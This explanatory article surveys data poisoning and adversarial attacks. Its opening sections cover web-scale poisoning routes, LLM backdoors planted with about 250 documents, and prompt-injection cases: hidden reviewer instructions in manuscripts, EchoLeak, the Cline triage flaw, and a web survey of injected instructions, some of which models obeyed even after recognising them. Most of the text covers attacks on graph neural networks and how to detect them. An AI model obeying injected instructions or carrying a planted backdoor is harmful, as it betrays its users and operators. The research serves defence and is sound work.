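Developers collect much of their training data from the open web, where attackers can publish what they like. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get altered material into well-known collections. Some collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domain names on a list expire, and whoever buys them controls what later users download from them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

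For text, Carlini and colleagues looked at Wikipedia, which developers usually download as periodic snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into about 6.5% of the articles. They showed that both routes were open but did not poison any collection themselves.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would need to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents in the training data in which the trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

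About 250 documents were enough to poison the model at every size tested, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger models are no harder to poison, and their larger training sets give an attacker more places to plant them.

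However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. This would be of little use to an attacker unless he wanted to make a service fail on certain inputs. The experiment did not show whether so few documents could teach a large model something more useful, such as writing insecure code when triggered. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering by the developer. Documents full of gibberish would be among the easiest to filter out.

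### Demonstrations, misuse and confirmed harm

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions, written in white or tiny text, in 17 research manuscripts whose authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told any language model reviewing the paper to judge it favourably. One author defended them as a trap for referees who leave their work to a chatbot. These were real attempts to influence a decision, made by people with no special access or expertise. Nikkei's report didn't establish that any paper got a better review because of the instructions.

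Most of the known cases involving commercial assistants are demonstrations rather than criminal attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite half a dozen reports of working injections against products in use. The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Cross recounts that an attacker could have used the flaw to extract data without the victim clicking on anything. The security researchers who found it told Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said it had affected no customers.

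At least one case went further. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan revealed a flaw in how the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used a language model to sort incoming bug reports. An instruction in a report's title could start a chain of steps leading to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Days later, someone used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline's makers withdrew it, and it installed another AI agent on their computers. The confirmed harm was this unwanted software, which was a legitimate program, but whoever published it could have chosen something worse.

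### Instructions already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues looked for injected instructions in a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, added pages found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, and checked the matches, partly by hand. About half the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. In the archive, the instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000.

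In the archive, 81% of the instructions came from the site's operator and under 2% from users' comments. The table shows the instructions' main aims, and an instruction may have more than one.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Forbid it to reuse personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make it reveal that it is a machine | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
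| Make it run a destructive command | 157 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class garbage as an offensive aim, but its main targets include crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy websites automatically, and a website owner who wants to spoil the copy is hardly malicious. The destructive commands and the attempts to extract information are closer to what security researchers fear, but together make up only about 1% of the total. Some of the promotional instructions are also plainly dishonest, including 502 that demand a positive review.

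Like those in the 17 manuscripts, the instructions were meant for software, and about 87% were invisible to human visitors. Most sat in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and others used tricks such as white letters on a white background.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for summaries, which gave 5,200 trials. The models followed the instructions in 81 trials (1.6%). Small models that received plain text followed them most often, in 8% of trials. Plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the model can't distinguish it from the rest of the page. Commercial models followed the instructions in 0.6% of trials and pointed out the injection in 25%. In six trials, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

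These rates are much lower than those for the strongest attacks in competitions, which is to be expected because just 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions and nobody had refined them against a particular model. The models could also only write a summary, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent with access to email or payments would do damage.

The survey probably undercounts the more serious attacks. A search for known phrases misses instructions in other languages or unusual wording, and a careful attacker could show the text only to AI visitors. The archive also leaves out private email and most pages behind a login, where the assistants with the most valuable access work. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found 32% more malicious injections in the same kind of archive in February 2026 than in November 2025.

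## How do attacks on graphs work, and what must the attacker control?

To mislead a graph neural network, an attacker usually has to change the graph, but most of its nodes and links belong to other people. By contrast, publishing a web page is often enough to influence a language model. The best-known graph attacks use different methods to select changes and make different assumptions about how much of the graph the attacker can alter.

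### A node that changes its label

Suppose every account in a network has a score of +1 (honest) or −1 (fraudulent). A simple model averages an account's score with those of its neighbours and labels the account by the sign of the result. An account with a score of +1 and two +1 neighbours has an average of 3/3 = 1, so the model labels it honest.

An attacker now links this account to −1 accounts. Three such links bring the average to zero. With a fourth, it becomes (3 − 4)/7 = −1/7, and the model labels the account fraudulent, although its owner has done nothing wrong. A fraudster could also link his own account to honest ones to raise its average.

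If an account has d neighbours with a score of +1 and the attacker adds k links to −1 accounts, the average is

(1 + d − k) / (1 + d + k)

which is negative once k is at least d + 2. An account with twenty +1 neighbours therefore needs 22 new links. Deleting links doesn't suffice in this model, because an account without neighbours still has its own score of +1.

A real GNN differs from this example. It has many features per node and learns in training how to weight them, so an attacker may find neighbours whose influence is much stronger than −1. Changes further away in the network also affect the result. Because a graph convolutional network scales links by degree, a neighbour whose only link is the new one counts five times as much as a neighbour with 49 links, since √(50/2) = 5. The operator may also retrain the model on the altered network, which changes the weights. The example also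 assumes that the account still deserves its old label after the change.

### Nettack, step by step

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, by Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Stephan Günnemann, introduced Nettack, the first attack on GNNs that could both add and delete links. Nettack is designed to change the label of one chosen node, the target, in five steps.

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the original network. The surrogate is a graph convolutional network with two rounds, but without the non-linear function between them. Its scores for every node and label reduce to

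   S = Ã² X W

   where Ã is the scaled table of links, X holds the nodes' features and W the learned weights. The square reflects the two rounds.
2. The program lists the permitted changes. Each must involve a node that the attacker controls. The program rejects changes to links that would visibly shift the distribution of degrees across the network. It adds a feature, such as a word in a paper's abstract, only if that word tends to occur with words the paper already contains.
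3. It scores every permitted change by how far the change would raise

   (highest score among the wrong labels) − (score of the correct label)

   for the target. When this difference is positive, the surrogate mislabels the target. Because the surrogate is so simple, the program can calculate the exact effect of adding or deleting a link without recomputing the whole network.
4. It makes the change with the highest score, updates the network and returns to step 2, until it has used up the budget. This is a greedy method: it takes the best single change each time and may miss a better combination.
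5. The researchers train the real target model on the altered network and check whether it mislabels the target.

The attack's budget was the target's degree (its number of links) plus two, which is the number of links the simple model above requires. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 scientific papers, an average of about three changes was enough to flip the surrogate model's prediction. The average paper in that network has between five and six links, so the simple model would have needed seven or eight.

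In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own links and features. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only five of the target's neighbours. The researchers also tried adding links from the target to random nodes with a different label. The table shows how many targets a retrained graph convolutional network still labelled correctly. Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs records links between political blogs.

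| Network | No attack | Nettack, direct | Random links to the target | Nettack through five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 1% | 61% | 67% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 2% | 60% | 62% |
| PolBlogs | 93% | 6% | 36% | 86% |

Calculating which changes to make renders a direct attack far more damaging. But adding random links to the target did more damage than carefully chosen changes through its neighbours, both on all three networks and against the two other kinds of model tested. Control over the target's links therefore helps an attacker more than a clever algorithm does, although the random attack did use the nodes' correct labels.

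In the simple model, working through neighbours is hard. If an account has twenty +1 neighbours and the attacker can't touch the account's links, he has to turn eleven of those neighbours to −1, so controlling five isn't enough.

Nettack's default attacker knows the entire network, every node's features and the training labels, but not the target model. The researchers also tested the program with only part of the network, starting with the target's surroundings. A direct attack still did considerable damage with 10% of the nodes, while the influencer attack needed 75% of them and more changes.

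Well-connected nodes were hardly safer than others. After the attack, the target model correctly labelled 5% of targets with more than 100 links and 0.3% of those with five or fewer. However, the number of changes allowed grows with the target's number of links, so the attacker could make over 100 changes when attacking one of the well-connected nodes. A limit of ten changes per target might have protected these nodes much better.

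### Poisoning a whole network

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, attacked a model's overall accuracy instead of its answer for one node. Their method, known as Metattack, trains a surrogate for 100 steps, then works back through all of them to estimate how a slight change to each link would affect the model's loss after training. If g is this estimate for a pair of nodes and a is 1 when they are linked and 0 when they aren't, the pair's score is

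score = g × (1 − 2a)

The bracket is 1 for a missing link that the program could add and −1 for an existing link that it could delete. The program makes the permitted change with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats both steps until it has used up the budget. Because the attacker knows the correct labels of only 10% of the nodes, he uses the surrogate's predictions for the rest.

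Changing 5% of the links raised a graph convolutional network's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, classifying the papers by their words alone would then have been more accurate. About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML added a link, mostly between papers with different labels.

The damage happens almost entirely in training. Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the links in Cora-ML and gave the altered network to a model trained on the original. The model's accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. A model trained on the altered network reached 52%, even when it classified the original network. These changes therefore do little harm to a model that was trained before the attack and isn't retrained.

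In Metattack, the attacker can add or delete a link between almost any two nodes and knows all the data, but not the model. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML means about 400 additions or deletions. The attack was much less effective with data on only 30% of the nodes, even when it could change 10% of the links. The error rate on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%. On Citeseer it went from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error, although the error rate of another kind of model rose by about three points.

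### Adding fake nodes

Node injection leaves the existing network alone. The attacker adds nodes of his own, gives them features and links them to genuine nodes. If A is the table of existing links, the new table is

A′ = [ A  Bᵀ ; B  0 ]

where the semicolon separates the upper rows from the lower ones, B records the links between fake and genuine nodes, and Bᵀ is the same table turned on its side. This is the form used in *GANI* (2022), where fake nodes have no links to one another. The attacker chooses B and the fake nodes' features but can't change A. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) filled in the links and features one at a time, either to lower accuracy in general or to give chosen nodes a particular label. Most later programs also calculate the changes on a surrogate, while *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) learns by trial and error without one.

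Controlling the features makes up for the attacker's lack of control over other people's links. In the simple model, a single fake neighbour with a score of −4 would flip the account with two +1 neighbours, because (3 − 4)/4 = −1/4.

In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested an attack limited to one fake node with one link, either to the target or to one of its neighbours. They kept the fake node's features within the range found among genuine nodes and did not retrain the target model. When they prepared the attack on the same kind of model as the target, it left 100% of nodes mislabelled in a network of Reddit posts, 98.6% in a network of Amazon products and 95.0% in Citeseer.

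The attack was prepared on a graph convolutional network and then tried on two other kinds of model, about which the attacker knew nothing. The reported figures include nodes that the model would have mislabelled without the attack.

| Network | Model | Mislabelled before | Mislabelled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GAT | 8.5% | 94.6% |
| Reddit | APPNP | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| Amazon products | GAT | 24.3% | 95.0% |
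| Amazon products | APPNP | 18.6% | 99.1% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 21.1% | 36.5% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 19.9% | 28.9% |

The attack barely transferred on Citeseer, probably because its features are binary. Each one records whether a paper contains a particular word, whereas the attacker can set the features of a Reddit post or a product to any number within the permitted range. The number of words also matters. When Tao and colleagues limited the fake paper to the average number of words instead of the maximum, the success rate on the familiar model fell from 95% to 87%.

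The Reddit result may also be partly due to sampling. The graph was the largest connected group among 12,000 randomly chosen posts, so each post lost its links to posts outside the sample. The remaining posts had 3.7 links on average, and the predicted labels of nodes with few neighbours are the easiest to change.

Computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker. Tao and colleagues developed a faster program because they considered their first one too slow for practical use, but even the first took only 1.17 seconds per target on Reddit, a short wait for a fraudster with a handful of targets.

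### What tighter limits cost the attacker

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) argues that attackers on a social network usually have a few bot accounts and can't hack celebrities' accounts. In the paper, the attacker can alter only 1% of all nodes, and none of the 10% with the most links (30% in a stricter version). The attacker changes the nodes' features but not their links, and can't see the model's parameters or outputs.

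With so little information, the attacker mainly has to decide which nodes to alter. The program traces walks from every node, following links at random for four steps. A node where many of these walks end influences many others. After choosing a node, the program skips its direct neighbours and ignores nodes that the choice has probably already flipped, since fooling the model twice about the same node gains nothing.

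The table gives the share of nodes labelled correctly. JKNet is a GNN that combines the results of all its rounds. It used seven rounds here, and the graph convolutional network (GCN) used two.

| Network and model | No attack | Random nodes, top 10% protected | Chosen nodes, top 10% protected | Chosen nodes, top 30% protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| Cora, JKNet | 86.2% | 68.8% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
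| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Citeseer, JKNet | 72.9% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| PubMed, GCN | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| PubMed, JKNet | 85.8% | 75.9% | 62.1% | 69.2% |

Protecting the top 30% of nodes instead of the top 10% reduced the attack's effect by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not include an attack with no nodes protected in this comparison, so the effect of protecting the first 10% is unknown. The type of model made a bigger difference than the extra protection. An altered feature can influence nodes up to seven links away in JKNet but only two in the GCN, which may be why the attack was so much more effective against JKNet.

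This attacker still needs to know which features to change and in which direction. Ma and colleagues assume he would know this from experience with the subject, as a spammer knows which words look suspicious. But the features in their data had no readable meaning, so they took this information from the target model, averaged over all nodes. An attacker who had to guess might do worse.

*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* removes other kinds of knowledge. Its program, TANDIS, knows neither the type of model nor the nodes' labels, nor even whether the operator uses the network to label nodes or to predict new links. It tries to change the target's surroundings as much as possible. If N is the set of nodes within a few links of the target before the attack and N′ the set afterwards, the distortion is

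1 − (number of nodes in both sets) / (number of nodes in either set)

If the target has ten nodes within reach and a new link adds thirty more, the distortion is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Finding the best combination of changes takes too long on a large network, so TANDIS learns from practice which changes are likely to distort the target's neighborhood most.

On Cora, one change per target lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 81.6% to about 66%, five changes lowered it to 47%, and twenty to 34%. GraphSAGE, another GNN design, was more resistant, and the same numbers of changes lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 79%, 69% and 48%. The effect also depended on the task. On PubMed, a single change reduced the graph convolutional network's accuracy at labelling nodes by 42% of its original value, but its accuracy at predicting links by only 3.5%.

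TANDIS was compared only with other attacks that have little information, so it is unclear how much knowing the model or the task would help an attacker. With budgets of a similar size, Nettack left 1% of its targets correctly labelled, which suggests that this knowledge helps a lot. But Nettack could also change features, and the two studies chose their targets differently.

TANDIS greatly reduces what the attacker must know but only slightly reduces what the attacker must control. Every change adds or deletes one of the target's own links, as in Nettack's direct attack. The node at the other end must be one the attacker can use, such as a bot.

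### Who can create or delete a link?

Whether an attacker has this control depends on the kind of network. The table describes the usual rules.

| Network | Who can create a link | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations between papers | The author of the citing paper, without asking the cited author | Hardly anyone after publication, short of a correction or retraction |
| Social network | A follower alone, or two friends by agreement | Either person |
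| Payments between accounts | Whoever sends the money; the recipient usually can't prevent it | Nobody but the company that keeps the records, as a refund only adds another payment |
| Knowledge base that anyone can edit | Any editor, between any two entries | Any editor, until someone restores it |

An outsider has the freedom that Metattack assumes only in the last of these networks. An editor can connect two entries he has nothing to do with, though others may soon undo the change. The change may only need to last until the operator next copies the data, as with the Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues studied. If a company maintains the knowledge base itself, an outsider would have to get false information into the sources the company uses.

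In the other three networks, the attacker must control at least one of the two nodes that a link connects. He can't make an old paper cite another old paper, two strangers become friends or one customer pay another without hijacking their accounts or breaking into the operator's database. Most of Metattack's changes add links, so this limit matters less for deletions, but the links it adds also connect other people's nodes.

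An attacker who controls only one end of a link can often affect the node at the other end, because the models in these studies treat links as running both ways. A new paper that cites an old one can therefore affect the old paper's label without its author's consent. A small payment to an honest customer could affect that customer's label in the same way. An operator can prevent this by letting information flow in only one direction, for instance by judging a paper by the works it cites and not by those that cite it. The model would then lose whatever it could have learned from the other direction.

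Control is also easier to get when the target is the attacker's own account. A fraudster who wants to look honest controls one end of every link to his account, so he can try something like Nettack's direct attack. He can pay honest shops or follow respectable people, but he can't erase his past payments to other fraudsters. If he made many of those payments, he needs many new links to outweigh them.

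Adding nodes is usually the easiest way to mislead a model about somebody else. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an attacker can open fake accounts but doesn't control the people whose links earlier attacks rearranged. Tao and colleagues add that changing existing nodes or links requires access to the database. An attacker who opens a new account needs nobody else's password, can fill in most of the profile, and controls one end of each of the account's links.

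How easy it is to add a fake node varies. Opening a social media account takes minutes, but a bank checks the customer's identity, and a citation database may list only papers from recognised publishers. The attacker also can't choose every feature, since a new account can't have a ten-year history. On a network of mutual friendships, a fake account has no links until somebody accepts its request. That person doesn't have to be the target, because the fake node in Tao and colleagues' attack could also link to one of the target's neighbours. Someone who turns down all strangers may therefore still be exposed through a friend who accepts one.

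## Can anyone notice a changed graph, and is the right answer still the same?

Nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, so researchers usually judge whether an attack would go unnoticed by comparing the graph's statistics before and after it. A graph can pass this test even when the right answers for many of its nodes have changed, so researchers need separate evidence that those answers are still the same.

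### What takes the place of the eye

The usual tests give every node three numbers. One is its degree, and the other two measure clustering and homophily:

- The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among the node's neighbours that have a link between them. Someone with four friends has six pairs of friends, and if three of those pairs know each other, the coefficient is 0.5.
- Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. For a single node u, one can measure it as

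  h(u) = sim( X(u), Σ X(j) / √(d(j) · d(u)) )

  where the sum runs over u's neighbours j, X stands for a node's features, d for its degree and sim for cosine similarity.

A test then compares how these numbers are distributed before and after the attack. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value x at which the two distributions differ most:

D = max | share of nodes at or below x before − share at or below x after |

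If 40% of accounts had at most three links before the attack and 35% have at most three afterwards, D is at least 0.05. The change counts as significant if a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Nettack's rule about degrees uses a different test, which fits a curve to the original degrees and measures how well the altered degrees match it.

Tests that compare degree distributions only detect changes to many nodes. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D has to reach about 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level, which means the degrees of about 100 papers have to cross the same value. An attacker who adds five links to one paper changes the degrees of only six papers, so the test will miss the attack whichever links he chooses.

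*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* points out that an attacker could even rewire the entire network without changing any node's degree. Suppose one link joins two honest accounts, A and B, and another joins two fraudulent accounts, X and Y. The attacker replaces them with links from A to Y and from X to B. Each account has as many links as before, but both links now join an honest account to a fraudulent one. If the attacker repeats this swap across the network, most accounts end up with neighbours of the opposite kind, but D is still exactly zero because no node's degree has changed.

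This criticizes the test rather than proposing a practical attack, because an attacker can seldom delete links between strangers. Homophily is harder to preserve because it depends on the features of each new neighbour, but the study argues that in a large network an attacker can usually find nodes that have the wrong label and features similar to the target's.

### Attackers who know the test

In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined how well four of these tests withstand an adaptive attacker. Two of the tests compared degrees, one compared clustering and one compared homophily. They attacked Cora with PGD, a gradient-based method, increasing the number of links by 4% to 20%. The adaptive attacker first collected four times as many harmful links as it was allowed to add. It then added links from this pool one at a time, always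 choosing the one that kept the test's score lowest.

This cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% on three of the four tests. The attack's effect on the model's accuracy shrank by at most 2 percentage points, and in two cases it grew. This is probably because a network has many more potential harmful links than an attacker needs, so the attacker can discard the conspicuous ones.

A second experiment measured how large an adapted attack has to be before the tests detect it. The scores stayed near zero until the added links reached 5% to 12% of the original number. No test gave a significant result below 10%, which is more than 500 links on Cora.

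Both experiments used one attack on one small network. The researchers also tailored each attack to a single test, so an operator who ran all four tests might detect more. But when Jo and colleagues extended the comparison to six networks, the four tests also failed to detect adapted attacks that added 2% new links.

### A detector that learns what a genuine link looks like

Jo and colleagues propose replacing fixed statistics with a trained detector, which scores each link separately:

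1. The detector starts from the network as it stands, including any links an attacker has added. It treats every existing link as an example of a genuine one, and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as counterexamples.
2. It scores each pair of nodes in three ways. One score comes from a GNN that runs on the network itself, another from a GNN that runs on a second network built from learned similarities, and the last from a direct comparison of the two nodes' features. The detector also learns how much weight to give each score.
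3. In every round of training, it drops the lowest-scoring links from its genuine examples, since the attacker's links are probably among them.

The researchers measure how noticeable an attack is with HideNSeek, which is the probability (AUC) that a detector scores a random genuine link higher than a random added one. They compared their detector with eleven alternatives on six networks and five attacks, each of which changed 10% of the links. It had the highest AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of network and attack they could run.

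Three of its five defeats were against PGD. The table shows the AUC for that attack, including results for three simple models that assess a link using only its nodes' degrees, clustering or homophily.

| Network | Trained detector | Degree | Clustering | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.874 | 0.738 | 0.630 | 0.731 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.931 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
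| Cora-ML (citations) | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.808 |
| LastFM Asia (friendships) | 0.853 | 0.252 | 0.697 | 0.896 |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 0.880 | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.759 |

A different simple model beats the detector on each of the last three networks. The degree model does very well on the Wikipedia networks but much worse than guessing on the friendship network. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect is therefore better off with the trained detector, whose AUC never falls below 0.85.

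The detector can train without a clean copy of the network, but calculating the AUC requires knowing which links the attacker added. HideNSeek is therefore a tool for researchers who have carried out an attack themselves. It can't tell an operator whether an attack has taken place, because its score is undefined for a network with no added links. The score measures how odd the added links look, not how many there are, which helps to explain why it is high even for small attacks.

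An operator would have only the list of scores and would need to choose a cutoff score. Against Metattack on Cora, the detector's AUC was 0.894, so on average about 11% of the genuine links, or 560, look more suspicious than an added one. With the same AUC on a network of ten million links, about a million genuine links would. A program could delete the most suspicious links automatically and accept the loss of some genuine ones, but staff couldn't check them all by hand.

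Comparing today's network with last month's would narrow the search to new links, but real networks grow, and most new links are legitimate. The study also tested no network larger than 7,624 nodes, although the researchers calculate that computing time should grow only slightly faster than the number of links.

An adaptive attacker could lower the detector's score too, though not by as much as he could lower the scores of the older tests. The attack in the main comparison was fairly mild, because the attacker could only change the order in which he added a fixed set of links. An attacker who searched for new links to evade the detector might do better.

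Changes to features may be easier to spot. Nettack's rule about which words tend to occur together, when used as a detector, had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.77 against two attacks on Cora's features, one of them the attack by Ma and colleagues. A trained detector reached 0.77 to 0.94. Jo and colleagues also observe that some attacks add fractional amounts to features that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a word, which makes the changes obvious.

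### Fake nodes that don't fit in

Adding nodes gives an attacker more freedom than changing links, but it can also leave a clearer trace. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proves the first point for a simplified GNN. An attacker can replace any link he would add between two existing nodes with a fake node linked to both, and choose its features to have the same effect on the target. He can then adjust those features to do more damage.

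However, each adjustment makes the fake node less like its target. For example, the fake neighbour with a score of −4 in the simple averaging model would be easy to spot because no real account has such a score. In the study's experiments, node injection produced a cluster of nodes with unusually low homophily, while changes to existing links hardly affected the distribution of homophily. A homophily test is therefore much more useful for detecting fake nodes than for detecting rewiring.

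A defence can exploit this by ignoring any link between nodes whose features are too dissimilar, for example those with a cosine similarity of zero or less. The attacker's answer is to make the fake nodes blend in. His program looks for the links and features that maximise

damage to the surrogate model + λ × average homophily of the fake nodes

where λ sets how much he values the disguise. The table shows the effect on TDGIA, one of the strongest earlier injection attacks. The middle columns give the accuracy of the best defence based on homophily, and the last gives that of a model that ignores links altogether.

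| Network | No attack | Fake nodes | Disguised fake nodes | Model without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Products bought together | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Large citation network | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

The defence stops most of the damage from undisguised fake nodes. When the fake nodes are made to resemble their neighbours, however, the defended model does worse than one that ignores the graph's connections and judges each node by its own features. Disguised nodes do less harm than undisguised ones to a model without such a defence, so the attacker has to guess what the operator has installed.

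Ignoring links between dissimilar nodes also relies on genuine neighbours being alike. Jo and colleagues tested a detector that compares only the features of the two linked nodes. It had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 on the citation and friendship networks but only 0.45 to 0.59 on the two Wikipedia networks, where most links join pages with different labels. A payment network may have the same problem, because a shop and its customers have little in common.

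### When the right answer changes

An attack that passes every test may still be invalid, because the changes can make the model's new answer correct. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measures how often this happens in artificial networks generated by fully known rules. Each node receives one of two labels at random, and its features are drawn from a bell curve centred on the average for that label. Any two nodes have a 0.63% chance of being linked if their labels match and a 0.15% chance if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, each node has about four links on average, similar to Cora.

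Because the rules are known, the study can calculate which label is more probable for any node, given its features and links. No model can be more accurate on average, so the study uses this calculation as a reference classifier. If added links make the other label more probable, the study counts the correct answer as changed.

An altered graph is then truly adversarial for a node only if it meets three conditions:

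- the model agreed with the reference classifier before the change;
- the reference classifier gives the same answer after the change as before;
- the model gives a different answer after the change.

Ordinary tests of attacks check only the model's answers, so they miss the distinction in the second row of this table, which assumes the model was right to begin with.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
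|---|---|---|
| Correct answer stays the same | Correct | Adversarial example |
| Correct answer changes | Over-robust | Correct, but counted as a successful attack |

The study linked each node to as many nodes with the other label as the budget allowed and recorded how often the correct answer changed. That rate depends on how much the features reveal about the label, so each column gives the accuracy achievable from the features alone.

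| Links added per node | Features alone: 68% | 83% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is the budget Nettack used. If the classification depends heavily on links, an attacker who uses all of that budget to add links to nodes with the wrong label nearly always changes the correct answer too. The percentages are of nodes, not of all the changes a budget permits, and an attacker who stops early may leave the correct answer unchanged.

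A node's degree matters because its existing links are also evidence for the correct answer. On average, the correct answer changed after at most as many link changes as the node had links, except where the features alone determined it. A budget of three link changes is therefore large for a node with two neighbours and small for one with thirty.

### Two old neighbours and four new ones

The simple averaging model changed its answer for an account with two neighbours once an attacker had added four links to accounts of the other kind. In the artificial networks, one can work out whether that change of answer is a mistake. Nodes with the same label are about 4.2 times as likely to be linked as nodes with different labels, so each link multiplies the odds by 4.2 in favour of the neighbour's label. To a close approximation,

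odds of the old label = (odds from the features) × 4.2^(neighbours with that label − neighbours with the other)

The two old neighbours favour the old label by 4.2², or about 18 to 1, while the four new ones favour the new label by 4.2⁴, or about 311 to 1. Together the links favour the new label by about 18 to 1, so the old label is still correct only if the node's features outweigh those odds. When features alone identify 68% of nodes correctly, fewer than one node in a hundred has features that strong, so a model that changes its answer is right for nearly all such nodes.

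After only one added link, the links still favour the old label by 4.2 to 1, so a model that changes its answer at that point has probably made a mistake.

### Models that hold out too long

Over-robustness means that a model keeps its old answer after the correct one has changed. Suppose a model gives the same answer after each of five added links, but the correct answer changes with the fourth. The model was right to keep its answer through the first three links but not the last two, so 40% of its apparent robustness is over-robustness.

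Every GNN in the study was over-robust to some degree. The table shows the share for a graph convolutional network when the budget equals the node's degree. Its columns again give the accuracy possible from the features alone.

| Attack | Features alone: 59% | 68% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the most similar nodes with the other label | 30.3% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
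| GR-BCD, which uses the target model's own gradients | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

The share is smallest for the strongest attacks. In these networks, every link to a node with the other label changes the true odds by the same amount, but some links influence the model much more than others. A strong attack picks the most influential links, so it usually flips the model's answer before the correct one changes. This is good evidence that real adversarial graphs exist and that GNNs are vulnerable to them.

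Results from a weak attack can be seriously misleading. When the attacker linked targets to random nodes with the other label, the ordinary measure of robustness ranked label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along the links, as the least robust. When the features revealed little, it was actually the most robust, because it changed its answer at about the point where the correct answer changed. Adding label propagation to the graph convolutional network reduced the 30.3% in the table to 20.9% and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%.

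The study ran Nettack with and without its test that the network's degrees are preserved, using a second kind of artificial network with a more realistic spread of degrees. It measured nearly the same over-robustness both times, so an attack that passes this test is no more likely to be valid.

Over-robustness can also help a criminal. If he takes over an honest person's account and starts dealing with other criminals, an over-robust model will keep classifying the account as honest, so he doesn't need to calculate an attack.

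### From artificial networks to real ones

The exact percentages apply only to the artificial networks. Nobody knows the rules that produced a real network, so the evidence there is indirect. On Cora-ML, the researchers linked each paper to similar papers on one other subject until a graph convolutional network changed its answer. Most papers withstood several times as many new links as they originally had, and half of those with a single link withstood more than ten. In the artificial networks, the correct answer would usually have changed long before that, so the researchers suspect over-robustness in Cora-ML too.

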